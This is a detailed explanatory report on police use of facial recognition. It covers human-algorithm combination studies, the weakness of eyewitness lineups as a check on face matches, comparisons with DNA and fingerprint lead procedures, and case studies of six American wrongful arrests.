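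Researchers can average a person's judgment with an algorithm's by converting the algorithm's score to the human rating scale. In the 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues, the best algorithm had an AUC of 0.96 alone. The median AUC rose to 1.00 when it was combined with one examiner, which was better than two examiners together. The combination also reduced high-confidence errors more than adding a second person did. The weakest of the four algorithms did not improve an examiner's accuracy.

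Those algorithms dated from 2015 to 2017, and no one seems to have repeated the comparison with today's leading systems. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the 2018 data and an earlier test of 73 people, still using algorithms from 2015 and 2017. They found that averaging two partners' judgments is more accurate than relying on the better partner alone only if the two are similarly accurate.

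In a simple model, the algorithm has sensitivity d₁, the person has a lower sensitivity d₂, and their errors are independent and equal in size. The average of their judgments has sensitivity (d₁ + d₂)/√2, which exceeds d₁ only if d₂ is more than about 0.41 × d₁. Below that threshold, averaging in the person's judgment makes the result less accurate than the algorithm's alone.

| | Earlier test, 73 people | 2018 test, 184 people |
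|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's AUC | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Lowest useful AUC for the person, by the model | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Lowest useful AUC for the person, as measured | 0.855 | 0.770 |

The higher limit in the earlier test could mean that people and the algorithm erred on some of the same pairs.

On that test, averaging each person's judgments with the algorithm's gave a worse result than the algorithm alone for 25% of the people. On the 2018 test, averaging everyone with the algorithm gave a mean AUC of 0.944, slightly below the algorithm's own. Averaging only the people close enough in ability to the algorithm, and otherwise using the algorithm's answer, raised the mean to 0.975. This figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the researchers chose the cut-off and measured each person's ability using the same answers they used to judge the method. An agency would have to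 judge ability from earlier tests, which predict later performance only moderately well.

As algorithms improve, fewer people will be able to help them. If an algorithm had an AUC of 0.9999 on some set of photographs, then under the model a human partner would need an AUC of about 0.94 to help, slightly better than the median examiner in 2018. Poor images would lower the algorithm's accuracy, but they could also leave the reviewer unable to help. In *Peepers & Pixels*, people were right on 50.7% of pairs when one face had 10 pixels between the eyes and on 35.9% when it had five, yet their average confidence was still above 70%.

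People who see an algorithm's answer and try to correct it usually do worse than the algorithm alone. To do better, Mueller and colleagues explain, they would have to correct the algorithm's errors and defer to it when they were wrong themselves, but they cannot reliably tell which case they are in. They don't need to if their answer is averaged with the algorithm's. If the algorithm's converted score is +2.8 and the person answers −1, the average is +0.9, so the person cannot overturn a clear result. If the score is −0.2 and the person answers +2, the average is also +0.9, but the person has decided the outcome. People therefore have most influence near the algorithm's cut-off, where more of its errors occur, according to *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*. They also answer without seeing the score, so the algorithm's mistakes can't sway them.

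This advantage may be smaller in a database search, where the reviewer sees only candidates that the algorithm has already scored highly. Among those candidates, the same score does less to separate the culprit from a look-alike, and averaging it with the reviewer's rating could push false matches over the cut-off. The pairs in these tests were not the top results of the algorithm that later scored them. Police would need to test the combination on real candidate lists, including lists that don't contain the culprit, before relying on it.

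### Obstacles in casework

NIST said in 2018 that forensic casework did not combine examiners' judgments with algorithms' scores, and in 2025 *Peepers & Pixels* found no evidence that agencies combined reviewers' judgments in this way.

Skilled people are scarce and slow, and using three examiners instead of one for every British police search would triple the estimated 11,000 hours of work a month. Pooling judgments is more practical for the few candidates whom police are about to investigate. Three super-recognizers would cost less than three examiners, but pooling their judgments would not cancel out their shared tendency to answer "same person".

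Combined judgments are also harder to explain in court. An examiner can point to the features behind a conclusion and answer questions about them, but nobody can do that for an average of +1.3, especially if part of it came from an algorithm. Tangen and colleagues note that courts would have to work out how to handle a decision shared among several people. They also warn that examiners may take less care if they expect others to catch their mistakes.

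An agency could avoid some of these difficulties by using the average only to decide whether a candidate is worth investigating. It would keep each person's rating and reasons on file, so a defense lawyer could see that one of the three had said "different people". If the case went to court, an examiner could testify about a separate, documented comparison.

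## What should be checked between a lead and an arrest?

Before an arrest, police should look for evidence that does not depend on the match, such as phone, payment or work records. They should search as hard for evidence that clears the person as for evidence that incriminates them. A witness who picks the candidate from a photo lineup adds little to a face match, because the software has already selected someone who looks like the culprit.

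### Why a witness is a poor check on a face match

Suppose a face search returns an innocent man who looks like a robber. His resemblance to the robber has no effect on where his phone was that evening, where he used his bank card or whether he was at work. But the same resemblance that misled the software can also mislead the victim, who compares his photograph with a memory of the robber's face.

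The same witness would be a good check on a fingerprint match. *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* (Fitzgerald, 2026) illustrates this with the Madrid bombing case. Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint resembled the true source's, but there was no reason for his face to resemble that person's too, so someone who had seen the bomber would probably have rejected Mayfield's photograph. Similarly, a fingerprint from the shop counter can test a face match.

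More witnesses do not solve the problem, because the same resemblance can fool all of them. Fitzgerald cites the case of Thomas Haynesworth, an innocent man. One crime victim accused him after seeing him on the street, and four more victims then picked him out of police lineups. Someone who has only watched the security video is another untrained face reviewer, not a witness.

Garvie (2023) points out that in a face search, the software and the officer already pick out a match from a set of photographs, as a witness does. A lineup then repeats that task. According to Fitzgerald, the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which develops standards for face comparison, tells agencies in draft guidance not to use an eyewitness identification as the only corroboration.

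Journalists have also overlooked the difference. FlowingData's *algorithm leads to arrest of the wrong person* (2020) quotes a New York Times passage listing evidence that police could have sought before arresting Robert Williams: eyewitness testimony, his phone's location, and proof that he owned the clothes in the video. His phone's location and the clothes would have been much better tests than an eyewitness.

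### Lineups built around a look-alike

The usual American lineup is a set of six photographs, one of the suspect and five of *fillers*, people whom the police know to be innocent. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025) advises choosing fillers who match the witness's description of the culprit. The police know the witness has made a mistake if the witness picks a filler, but not if the witness picks an innocent suspect.

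Argueta and colleagues tested what happens when the innocent suspect comes from a face search. They recruited 104 students and used police mugshots of Black men. Each student studied a photograph of a "culprit", then sorted eight more photographs by whether they showed him, and could not continue until the sorting was correct. After a one-minute break, the student saw six lineup photographs one at a time and said whether each was the culprit. Each student did this for six culprits.

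In some lineups, the suspect was the culprit. In the others, the suspect was the wrong man, the one face recognition software had ranked most similar to the culprit in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. All lineups for a given culprit used the same five fillers.

| Suspect in the lineup | Lineups | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Picked nobody | Average confidence in a pick (1 to 10) |
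|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culprit | 102 | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% | 7.5 |
| Look-alike from 500 images | 208 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% | 5.8 |
| Look-alike from 5,000 images | 208 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% | 5.4 |
| Look-alike from 24,000 images | 104 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% | 6.2 |

Students picked the look-alike from the largest gallery about 2.4 times as often as they picked the average filler, compared with only 1.3 times for the smallest gallery. The look-alikes from the largest gallery were also much closer to the culprit by the software's measure, while the fillers were deliberately chosen as moderate likenesses, ranked 21st to 25th in the middle gallery.

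For comparison, *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database* used experiments with crime videos to estimate that witnesses pick an innocent suspect in 4.9% of six-person lineups. The estimate assumes the suspect looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do.

The evidence on confidence is weaker and does not support Argueta and colleagues' conclusion that confidence rises with gallery size. Students who picked someone from the largest gallery's lineups were more confident than those who picked from the middle gallery's, but the difference between the largest and smallest galleries could be due to chance. The averages also include students who picked fillers, so they do not show how confident students were about the look-alike.

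The result for the largest gallery depends on only six look-alikes, so one or two unusually close ones could have raised the rate. The participants were students at one university, and all the faces came from one demographic group. The participants also learned the faces from photographs, while a real witness may see a face for only a few seconds during a crime and view the lineup weeks later.

Two other differences suggest that police lineups are riskier than those in the experiment. The search that led to Williams covered about 49 million photographs, roughly 2,000 times as many as the largest gallery tested. Police reviewers also reject weaker likenesses before the lineup, so the innocent people who reach it are probably those who look most like the culprit.

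A lineup can still remove some false matches. In the earlier example of 1,000 searches, a single reviewer accepted 241 culprits and 134 innocent people. If a witness to each crime then saw a lineup and chose as the students did, the results would be as follows.

| Check after the reviewer | Culprits still suspected | Innocent people still suspected | Share of leads that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
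| None | 241 | 134 | 36% |
| Lineup, look-alikes as in the 500-image gallery | 132 | 11 | 8% |
| Lineup, look-alikes as in the 24,000-image gallery | 132 | 27 | 17% |
| Lineup, look-alikes as convincing as the culprit | 132 | 74 | 36% |

In the last row, the lineup rules out almost half the culprits without making the remaining leads more reliable. Nobody has measured how closely a search of a national gallery matches this case.

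Police might try to make the lineup fairer by choosing fillers who look as much like the culprit as the suspect does. They could take these fillers from the rest of the candidate list, but one of those people could be the culprit, so police could no longer assume that a witness who picks a filler is mistaken. Similar-looking fillers from elsewhere would spread a witness's errors more evenly across the lineup, but would also make a guilty suspect harder to recognize.

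### Evidence-based suspicion

The American Psychology-Law Society recommended in 2020 that police have "evidence-based grounds to suspect that an individual is guilty" of the specific crime before putting that person in a lineup. This is an official statement of the society, a division of the American Psychological Association, but Newswise notes that it is not the association's own position.

The recommendation matters because the value of an identification depends on how likely the suspect was to be guilty beforehand. *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt* gives the extreme example of a police precinct whose suspects are almost never guilty, where even a confident identification deserves skepticism.

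The only estimate of how many suspects in real lineups are innocent comes from Houston. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) describes a study of 348 witnesses there, which estimated that 65% of the suspects were innocent. Nobody knew who was guilty, so the study used a statistical model of how often witnesses picked suspects and fillers. Wixted and Mickes also applied the model to laboratory lineups in which 35% of suspects were guilty. The model's estimates of that share were 32% for one lineup format and 37% for the other, which makes the Houston figure more believable.

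A database hit can make guilt much more likely than it was for suspects in Houston, an estimated 35% of whom were culprits. In the example of 1,000 searches, 64% of the candidates the reviewer accepted were culprits. If the recommendation required only a good chance of guilt, a reviewed face match might satisfy it.

But a lineup also depends on an innocent suspect looking no more like the culprit than the fillers do. In the model, each face produces a memory signal, and the witness picks the face with the strongest signal if it is strong enough. Signals for fillers and innocent suspects average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. For Houston lineups that showed all the photographs together, culprits' signals averaged 2.93, and witnesses needed a signal of at least 2.28 to make a confident choice.

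With those values, and with 35% of suspects guilty, about 97% of confident identifications of a suspect are correct. If a face search raised the average signal of innocent suspects from 0 to 1, the figure would fall to about 80%. Wixted and Mickes found no sign of such a bias in the Houston lineups, but a face search creates one by selecting people for their resemblance to the culprit.

A fingerprint or DNA hit can therefore justify a lineup, because it makes guilt more likely without selecting someone for resembling the culprit. A face match needs other evidence first, as an Indiana law now requires. The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties organization, argued in a court brief that a witness identification based solely on a face search is inherently suggestive. Detroit's police chief acknowledged that going straight from a search to a lineup can "taint the photo lineup", according to the ACLU's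 *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*.

### Leads and identifications in fingerprint and DNA work

The Houston Forensic Science Center, the crime laboratory that works with the city's police, calls its fingerprint leads *preliminary AFIS associations*. It can report one to officers when an examiner sees a possible match in the results of an AFIS search. The laboratory's *Latent Prints Case Management Policy* (2024) requires 30 days' notice for the analysis and comparisons needed in court.

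*Latent Print Comparison and Examiner Conclusions* (2020), from the research center CSAFE, describes a year of this work. In 2018, 17 examiners handled 20,494 latent prints and judged 44.8% of them good enough to search. They ran 11,812 searches, starting with the county database and trying the state and federal ones if the county search produced nothing. The searches led to 2,429 preliminary associations, about one for every five searches.

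Gardner, Kelley and Neuman (2021) found in *A Field Analysis of Laboratory Case Processing* that some examiners reported an association for 13.3% of the prints they searched and others for 27.1%. Part of the gap may come from differences in the prints they received, and the figures do not show how many of the reported associations were wrong. But if two examiners can disagree about whether a result is worth reporting, an officer should not treat the report as settled.

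DNA laboratories separate the two stages more strictly. American laboratories use the Combined DNA Index System (CODIS), and the FBI's *NDIS Operational Procedures Manual* (2019) distinguishes a "candidate match" from a "confirmed offender match". North Carolina's *Procedure for CODIS Hits* (2021) gives a new hit the status "Hit Confirmation Pending". For offenders in the federal database, the laboratory confirms the stored profile before releasing the person's name, according to *Federal DNA Database*.

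The FBI's *CODIS and NDIS Fact Sheet* explains that police can then use the hit to ask a court for a fresh sample from the person. The laboratory compares the new sample with the crime scene evidence. If someone had swapped or mislabeled samples when the profile entered the database, the new sample would not match.

A fresh sample cannot expose a false lead if an innocent person happens to share a partial profile with the culprit, because the new sample will match too. A true match can also point to the wrong person. *Combined DNA Index System (CODIS)* notes that the hit may identify someone who was at the scene but did not commit the crime. The head of the Dutch DNA database, which produces 200 to 400 matches a month, said that a match is only an indication and always needs further police work, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch DNA database tops 400,000 samples, 200 matches a month*.

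The fresh sample protects people from arrest only if police take it before making the arrest. A Florida judge found in 2023 that police routinely apply for a DNA warrant after they have arrested someone on a database hit. The order appears in the *Appendix to Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) from the Office of the Public Defender, Fifteenth Judicial Circuit of Florida. Testing after an arrest can still prevent a wrongful conviction, but anyone it clears has already been to jail.

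Face-search units could also withhold the name until someone has confirmed the match, for example through a blind second review. They have no equivalent of the fresh sample, because a new photograph of a look-alike usually still looks like the culprit.

### A follow-up sequence

An investigator with a face match could work through the checks below, starting with quick ones that the candidate will not notice. There seem to be no published figures for the cost of most checks, so the last column is a rough guide.

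| Step | False match it would expose | False match it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck the match against the candidate's other photographs | A likeness that appears only in one old or unusual photograph | Someone who resembles the culprit in every photograph | Minutes at a desk |
| Compare height, build, tattoos, and prison and work records | Someone with the wrong body, or who was in prison or at work | Someone of similar build whose whereabouts nobody recorded | Hours or days of calls |
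| Look for a physical link, such as fingerprints, DNA, a car or clothing | A look-alike, if the culprit's own traces point to someone else | A look-alike, if the culprit left no usable trace | Laboratory time |
| Obtain phone location and payment records | Someone who was elsewhere | Someone who lives near the scene, or whose phone was off | Usually a court order, and a wait |
| Ask the candidate for an account and check it | Someone with an alibi that police could not have known about | Someone who was alone | A guilty person learns of the investigation |
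| Show a lineup to a witness who saw the culprit | A candidate who looks unlike the culprit to the witness | A close look-alike | The witness's only uncontaminated test |

Argueta and colleagues cite research suggesting that if a gallery holds several photographs of the candidate and only one ranks high, the person in the probe may not be in the gallery. They also recommend using a photograph taken close to the date of the crime, since a person's appearance changes.

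The lineup comes last because police cannot repeat it. Wixted and Mickes advise testing a witness's memory of a suspect only once, since seeing the suspect's photograph can change the memory. The witness's confidence can also grow. The National Academies describe a victim who was 60% sure when she first picked Uriah Courtney's photograph and certain by his trial. DNA evidence cleared him after he had spent eight years in prison.

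For a fingerprint or DNA lead, a lineup is more useful and could come earlier. The investigator also has to ask whether the person had an innocent reason to leave the trace. Under Houston's policy, for example, the laboratory's first round of testing on a car burglary excludes prints from the outside of the vehicle, presumably because anyone walking past could have left them.

At every step, the investigator should try to clear the candidate as well as build a case. The *Eyewitness Identification policy* of the International Association of Chiefs of Police tells investigators to seek evidence that "either supports or eliminates" an identification. It helps to write down beforehand which result would count against the match. Otherwise an officer who believes in the match can interpret any result as support for it. For example, the officer could treat a phone near the scene as incriminating,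 but also treat a phone somewhere else as a sign that the culprit deliberately left it at home.

The strength of a result as evidence depends on how often innocent candidates would produce it. Suppose 80% of culprits carry a phone that shows them near the scene. If the candidate lives nearby, their phone might be there 40% of the time even if they are innocent, so finding it there only doubles the odds of guilt. If the candidate lives in another state, that chance might be 1 in 1,000, and the same finding multiplies the odds by 800.

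Suppose also that phone, payment and work records clear 60% of innocent candidates and wrongly appear to clear 5% of culprits. These rates are invented but plausible. Of the 241 culprits and 134 innocent people the reviewer accepted, 229 culprits and 54 innocent people would remain, and the share of wrong leads would fall from 36% to 19%. A lineup with look-alikes from the 24,000-image gallery would reduce that share about as much, to 17%, but would lose 109 culprits instead of 12.

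The records would still leave 54 innocent people under suspicion, so failing to clear someone does not confirm the match. Police should also have evidence that connects the person to the crime, such as the stolen goods or a fingerprint where only the culprit would have touched.

### When a lead will not wait

Police can reasonably object that they may not have time for these checks. Shops record over their video, thieves sell what they stole, witnesses forget, and a violent suspect may attack someone else. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) began giving officers preliminary fingerprint results and moved cases nearing the legal deadline for prosecution to the front of the queue, so that officers could act in time.

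Most of what can be lost while police check a lead is evidence, which they can secure without arresting anyone. They can copy the shop's video the same day and take the witness's description before showing any photographs. The federal Stored Communications Act lets them require a phone company to keep existing records for 90 days while they seek a court order. The match itself does not expire, and DNA hits can come decades after a profile enters the database, according to the North Carolina State Crime Laboratory's *Forensic Update* (2025).

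The quickest checks take so little time that urgency rarely justifies skipping them. Looking at the candidate's other photographs takes minutes, and a call to a prison or an employer can clear someone the same day. Houston's 30-day notice is the longest published delay, but it applies to comparisons for court, and an officer can investigate a preliminary association in the meantime.

Phone records are harder to justify. American police generally need a warrant for location history, and a judge may refuse one if a face match is the only ground for suspicion. The search also intrudes on innocent people. In the example, police would examine the movements of 375 people, 134 of whom had nothing to do with the crime. So it makes sense to use less intrusive checks first and seek phone records only for the candidates who remain. Police can also ask a candidate where he was, and he may be glad to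 show a phone or a receipt that proves he was elsewhere.

That conversation could prompt a guilty person to run or destroy evidence. When the risk is serious, police can watch the suspect while they finish the other checks. In the Florida case, the detective asked for surveillance to prevent further crimes while he prepared a search warrant, but other officers made the arrest before he had finished.

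If someone is in immediate danger, police may have to detain a suspect before they can check much. They can still run the fastest checks within hours and release the person if one of them contradicts the match. A shoplifting case has no such urgency, and if police decide it does not deserve days of work, it also does not justify arresting someone on a resemblance.

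## What went wrong in the known wrongful arrests?

In the six American cases described here, police treated a face match as an identification. In most cases, they then looked for confirmation from people who relied on the same resemblance. They usually had, or could quickly have obtained, evidence that pointed away from the person they arrested. In at least three cases, someone had compared the faces and accepted the wrong person.

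### How many cases are known

The ACLU keeps the most detailed public list. The ACLU knew of at least seven wrongful arrests in 2024. Yu and Wessler, who work for the organization, named 14 people in April 2026, and the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) raised the number to 15 in June. In September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project put it at 16 or more, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in jail for months?*

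The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine wrongful arrests in March 2026, a month before the list of 14. At least 11 of the 14 had been in the news by the end of March, so new cases explain little of the difference. The federation may have used an older list or a stricter definition.

It isn't obvious which arrests to count. Yu and Wessler include Jason Killinger, whose arrest in Reno, Nevada, began with a match by a casino's own system (Biometric Update, *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*). The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for Robert Dillon in July, omits Killinger from its survey of earlier cases but includes Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested over a $50 drug sale in 2015. Lynch maintained that the match was false but could not get enough records to challenge it.

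Neither list includes Jason Vernau or Alain Vizcay Osorio. Vernau spent three days in jail in Miami, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 896*. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) covers Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit in Kentucky. Adding these two to the ACLU's 15 gives 17.

### Two reviewers and a lineup in Detroit

The search that led police to Robert Williams is unusually well documented because the examiner who ran it testified under oath. In October 2018, a man in a hat stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The security video was dim, and he never looked at the camera. The following March, Detroit police sent three images to the Michigan State Police. Jennifer Coulson, an examiner there, chose one and cropped other people out of it.

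In the ACLU's *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), Coulson said she ran the image through two algorithms, which searched the state's collection of driver's license photographs and mugshots. Each returned 243 candidates, the fixed length of its list. A search of an FBI database returned nothing. Williams was ninth on one list and absent from the other. Coulson said she did "nothing" with the information that he was missing from the other list. No protocol required her to check whether other photographs of him also matched, and she did not recall checking.

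Coulson compared details such as the nostrils, lips and ear position, and found enough similarities to report Williams as a lead. She could not remember how many other candidates she had compared. The software had ranked eight photographs above his, so Coulson, a trained examiner, was the one who singled him out.

Coulson then sent her finished report for peer review to Angela Yankowski, her supervisor's supervisor, who agreed with it. Yankowski did not receive the candidate lists or Coulson's notes on the comparison. She therefore knew Coulson's conclusion, but the report package did not show that one of the two algorithms had not returned Williams as a candidate.

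Coulson testified that such a comparison is meant only to find a candidate for police to look into, not to identify anyone. Nobody from the Detroit police contacted her about the lead afterward.

The account of what the police did next comes mainly from Williams's lawyers, in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023). The search had matched his expired license photograph but not his current one. Detective Donald Bussa put the current photograph in a lineup and showed it to a security consultant who worked for the store. She had not been there during the theft but had watched the video, so she was in effect another face reviewer. She knew that a face search had produced the lead, and she looked at a still from the video while she chose.

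The police also had a license plate from other thefts that Bussa thought the same man had committed, but the plate had no connection to Williams. His lawyers say he was driving home from work, outside Detroit, when the theft happened. Police arrested him in front of his wife and daughters in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. James Craig, the police chief at the time, called the investigation "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The city later settled for $300,000 without admitting liability, according to the AI Incident Database.

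In February 2023, Detroit police also wrongfully arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, and held her for 11 hours over a robbery and carjacking. The Federation of American Scientists notes that surveillance footage showed the suspect was not pregnant. As with Williams, police had followed a facial recognition search with a photo lineup. Police leaders defended the software and blamed a detective's handling of the lineup, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*.

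The lineup was a poor way to tell the culprit from a look-alike, but Detroit's policy by then also required a second analyst to agree with a match and a supervisor to approve it before a detective received it. If the staff followed that policy, two analysts and a supervisor accepted the false match before the witness saw Woodruff's photograph.

### Leads that became identifications

Robert Dillon's lawsuit gives the most detailed account of what can happen after a search, though much of it is still allegation. In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave with him. An officer photographed the security video on a computer screen with his phone. The ACLU believes that these photographs, which showed the man's face in shadow and turned away, were used as the probe.

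James Walters, a sergeant in the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, ran the search. The investigating officer, Scott O'Connell, recorded the result in his notes as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. That figure is a similarity score, not the probability that the match is correct. According to the complaint, Walters did not tell O'Connell how many other candidates the search had returned or how they had scored, and nobody reviewed the match before Walters sent it.

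The complaint describes the following sequence:

- **December 15, 2023:** O'Connell phoned Dillon, who said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell replied that he was looking at Dillon's mugshot and the video and was convinced.
- **January 10, 2024:** The restaurant's manager picked Dillon from a lineup and wrote that she was 100% sure. She had earlier described the man as a regular customer.
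- **January 12:** A search of license plate readers found no trace of Dillon's two vehicles in the county around the date of the crime.
- **July 31:** After six months without further work on the case, O'Connell requested a warrant. He left out the phone call, the plate search, the distance and the manager's remark about a regular customer.
- **August 26:** A deputy arrested Dillon, who spent the night in jail.
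- **October 24:** Prosecutors dropped the charge. Dillon's lawyer had given them evidence that he was at work that day, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man*.

The man at the restaurant had apparently ordered his food online, so police might have been able to get his name from the order records. The ACLU believes they never asked for those records.

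Each agency involved has pointed to someone else's responsibility. The Jacksonville Beach police said that only the state attorney's office decides whether to go ahead with a warrant. The Jacksonville sheriff, whose office ran the search, said he would throw out an officer who offered him a face match as grounds for arrest. The Pinellas County sheriff's office, which operates the search system, told ABC News (*Man sues law enforcement*, 2026) that its training was clear and that the Jacksonville Beach officer had been wrong to treat a search result as grounds for arrest. The case also went through a prosecutor and a judge before the arrest, but they could not weigh evidence that O'Connell had left out.

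In Kimberlee Williams's case, the police did not know who had run the face search that produced her name. Between December 2019 and January 2020, a woman posing as account holders withdrew thousands of dollars from banks in three Maryland counties. A bank investigator sent the woman's picture to a mailing list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran the search and sent back the name and photograph of Williams, who lived in Oklahoma.

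The investigator told police in Montgomery County that the name came from facial recognition. According to the ACLU of Maryland, the detective there told the court only that the woman had been "identified" and that he had confirmed this by comparing photographs. Yu and Wessler write that the investigator told police in the other two counties even less, saying only that the suspect had been "recognized" as a woman under investigation in Montgomery County. One search by an unknown person thus led to charges in three counties, and the first charges appeared to support the later ones.

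Williams had social media posts tagged with her location in Oklahoma, and one of the fraudulent checks named a payee whom police never investigated. She spent 23 days in jail in Oklahoma, more than three months in Montgomery County and another two months in Prince George's County. Prosecutors had dropped all the charges by December 2021. This account comes from her lawyers, who asked the three police departments in April 2026 to investigate and apologize.

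### Alibis in another state

In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville bought a car from someone he met in a grocery store parking lot, then learned it was stolen. The sheriff's office searched with surveillance footage, and the software returned Jalil Richardson as an 85% match. Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed that he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*.

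Investigators showed a photo lineup to the witness and his brother. Richardson then spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. He says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

The sheriff's office said it was wrong to assume that facial recognition had been the deciding factor. That may be true if the detectives gave more weight to the lineup. But the lineup was the only other investigative step that Reason could identify, and Richardson was apparently in it only because of the facial recognition search.

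The case of Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, began with thefts from banks in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota, in April and May 2025. The thief used stolen identities and fake ID cards. Police ran the photograph from one of the cards through Clearview AI's software, which returned a picture of Lipps from social media.

Fargo's then police chief later admitted that his officers had misunderstood the search, according to Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026), a Hungarian summary of an ABC News report. They thought the software had also analyzed the banks' security video, but it had searched only the photograph on the card. The chief added that the person pictured on a fake ID is not necessarily the person who used it.

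His remark leaves open the possibility that the software was right. If the thief had copied a photograph of Lipps onto the card, even a perfect examiner would have confirmed the match. Comparing Lipps with the woman in the security video was a better test. Lipps says the woman had a different build and features and did not have Lipps's neck tattoo.

Police in West Fargo saw the same match that a neighboring department acted on, but they declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it, according to the lawsuit that Lipps filed in September 2026. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that the software license belonged to the West Fargo department, whose policy prohibited officers from relying on a match alone.

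US marshals arrested Lipps on July 14, 2025, and she remained in custody for 163 days, until December 24. She wrote that nobody interviewed her during the 108 days she spent in a Tennessee jail. Bank records showed that she was in Tennessee when the thefts occurred. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026) reports that the city acknowledged investigative errors in March 2026, but that police deny wrongdoing in response to the lawsuit.

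### Where the safeguards failed

The table combines testimony, press reports and claims by the people arrested. Much of its information about Dillon, Lipps and Kimberlee Williams is alleged.

| Person | Image searched | Who reviewed the match | Second reviewer | Lineup | Clearing evidence | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | Dim video still, face partly hidden by a hat | State police examiner | Yes, but saw only the finished report | Yes, with someone who had seen only the video | Drive home from work, another license plate | 30 hours |
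| Porcha Woodruff | Unclear | Unclear | Required by policy | Yes | Suspect not pregnant | 11 hours |
| Robert Dillon | Phone photos of a screen, face in shadow | Investigating officer; sergeant's role unclear | None before the result went out | Yes, with the restaurant manager | Distance, scar, plate search, work | One night |
| Jalil Richardson | Parking lot video, quality unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, with the witness and his brother | Distance, time cards | 86 days |
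| Angela Lipps | Photo on a fake ID | Fargo detective | West Fargo police declined to seek charges | None reported | Distance, tattoo, bank records | 163 days |
| Kimberlee Williams | Bank security image, quality unclear | Montgomery County detective | Police in two other counties | No | Distance, social media posts | Six months |

Someone may have looked at the faces in all six cases, but Robert Williams's is the only one in which a trained examiner is known to have compared them and a second person to have checked the comparison. Officers apparently compared the faces in Dillon's and Kimberlee Williams's cases already knowing whom the software had returned.

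These failures call for different remedies. A documented comparison by an examiner might have helped Dillon, who had a long scar on his face. An examiner had already made such a comparison in Robert Williams's case, which needed a blind second reviewer or a rule that a candidate who appears on only one of two lists should be treated with extra doubt. In Lipps's case, someone needed to ask how the searched photograph was connected to the thief.

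Checking where the person was at the time of the crime would have helped in nearly all of these cases, however the match arose. In four of the six, the person lived hundreds of miles from the crime. That distance is an obvious reason for an investigator to check, though it does not prove innocence, since people travel. The Jacksonville investigators could have asked Richardson's employer for his time cards before asking North Carolina to jail him.

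Similar failures occurred in the other cases on the ACLU's list. Yu and Wessler write that Michael Oliver had tattoos covering his arms, unlike the suspect, and that Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man police wanted. In Nijeer Parks's case, police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else. Lineups misled witnesses in at least seven of the 14 cases.

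Officers can also explain away evidence that contradicts a match. Killinger's valid driver's license showed that he was not the man the Reno casino had banned, but the arresting officer suggested that an employee of the state's licensing department might have been part of a conspiracy. After the arrest, a city prosecutor could not confirm the match and passed the case to a detective, Monique Sheahan. She watched police video of the banned man and saw that he was not Killinger.

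### Arrests that stay hidden

According to Biometric Update, court records show that Sheahan was under orders not to write up her conclusion. The case became public anyway because Killinger sued. Someone who does not know that police used a face search has no reason to question it, and a defense lawyer cannot challenge a match that appears in the file as a detective's identification.

The Washington Post found that police in several parts of the United States had not told defendants about the searches that led to their arrests, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 815*. Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU says some officers deliberately avoid making notes about these searches, Attack of the Fanboy reports. Nobody knows how common this is, because agencies can't count searches they didn't record.

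Even the cases that become public can take years to do so. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin in St. Louis in August 2021, but the press did not report the role of face recognition until January 2025. For Kimberlee Williams, the delay was almost five years. More wrongful arrests from the early 2020s may therefore still become public.

A search of old case files could find some of the wrongful arrests that are not yet known. Robert Williams's settlement requires Detroit to audit every case since February 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. Such an audit can identify a case only if its file mentions the face recognition search. In Britain, the police inspectorate found in November 2026 that forces were not recording how they used face searches, according to Big Brother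 Watch, a group that campaigns against surveillance.

### The missing denominator

The known cases are poor evidence of how often human review works, because each of them is a failure. When a reviewer rejects a false match, nobody is arrested and no reporter hears about it. Coulson testified that she wrote up a comparison only if it produced a lead, so even Michigan's complete files would not show how many wrong candidates she had rejected. West Fargo's decision not to charge Lipps is a rare known example of a department stopping at a weak lead, and it became public only because Fargo went ahead with charges.

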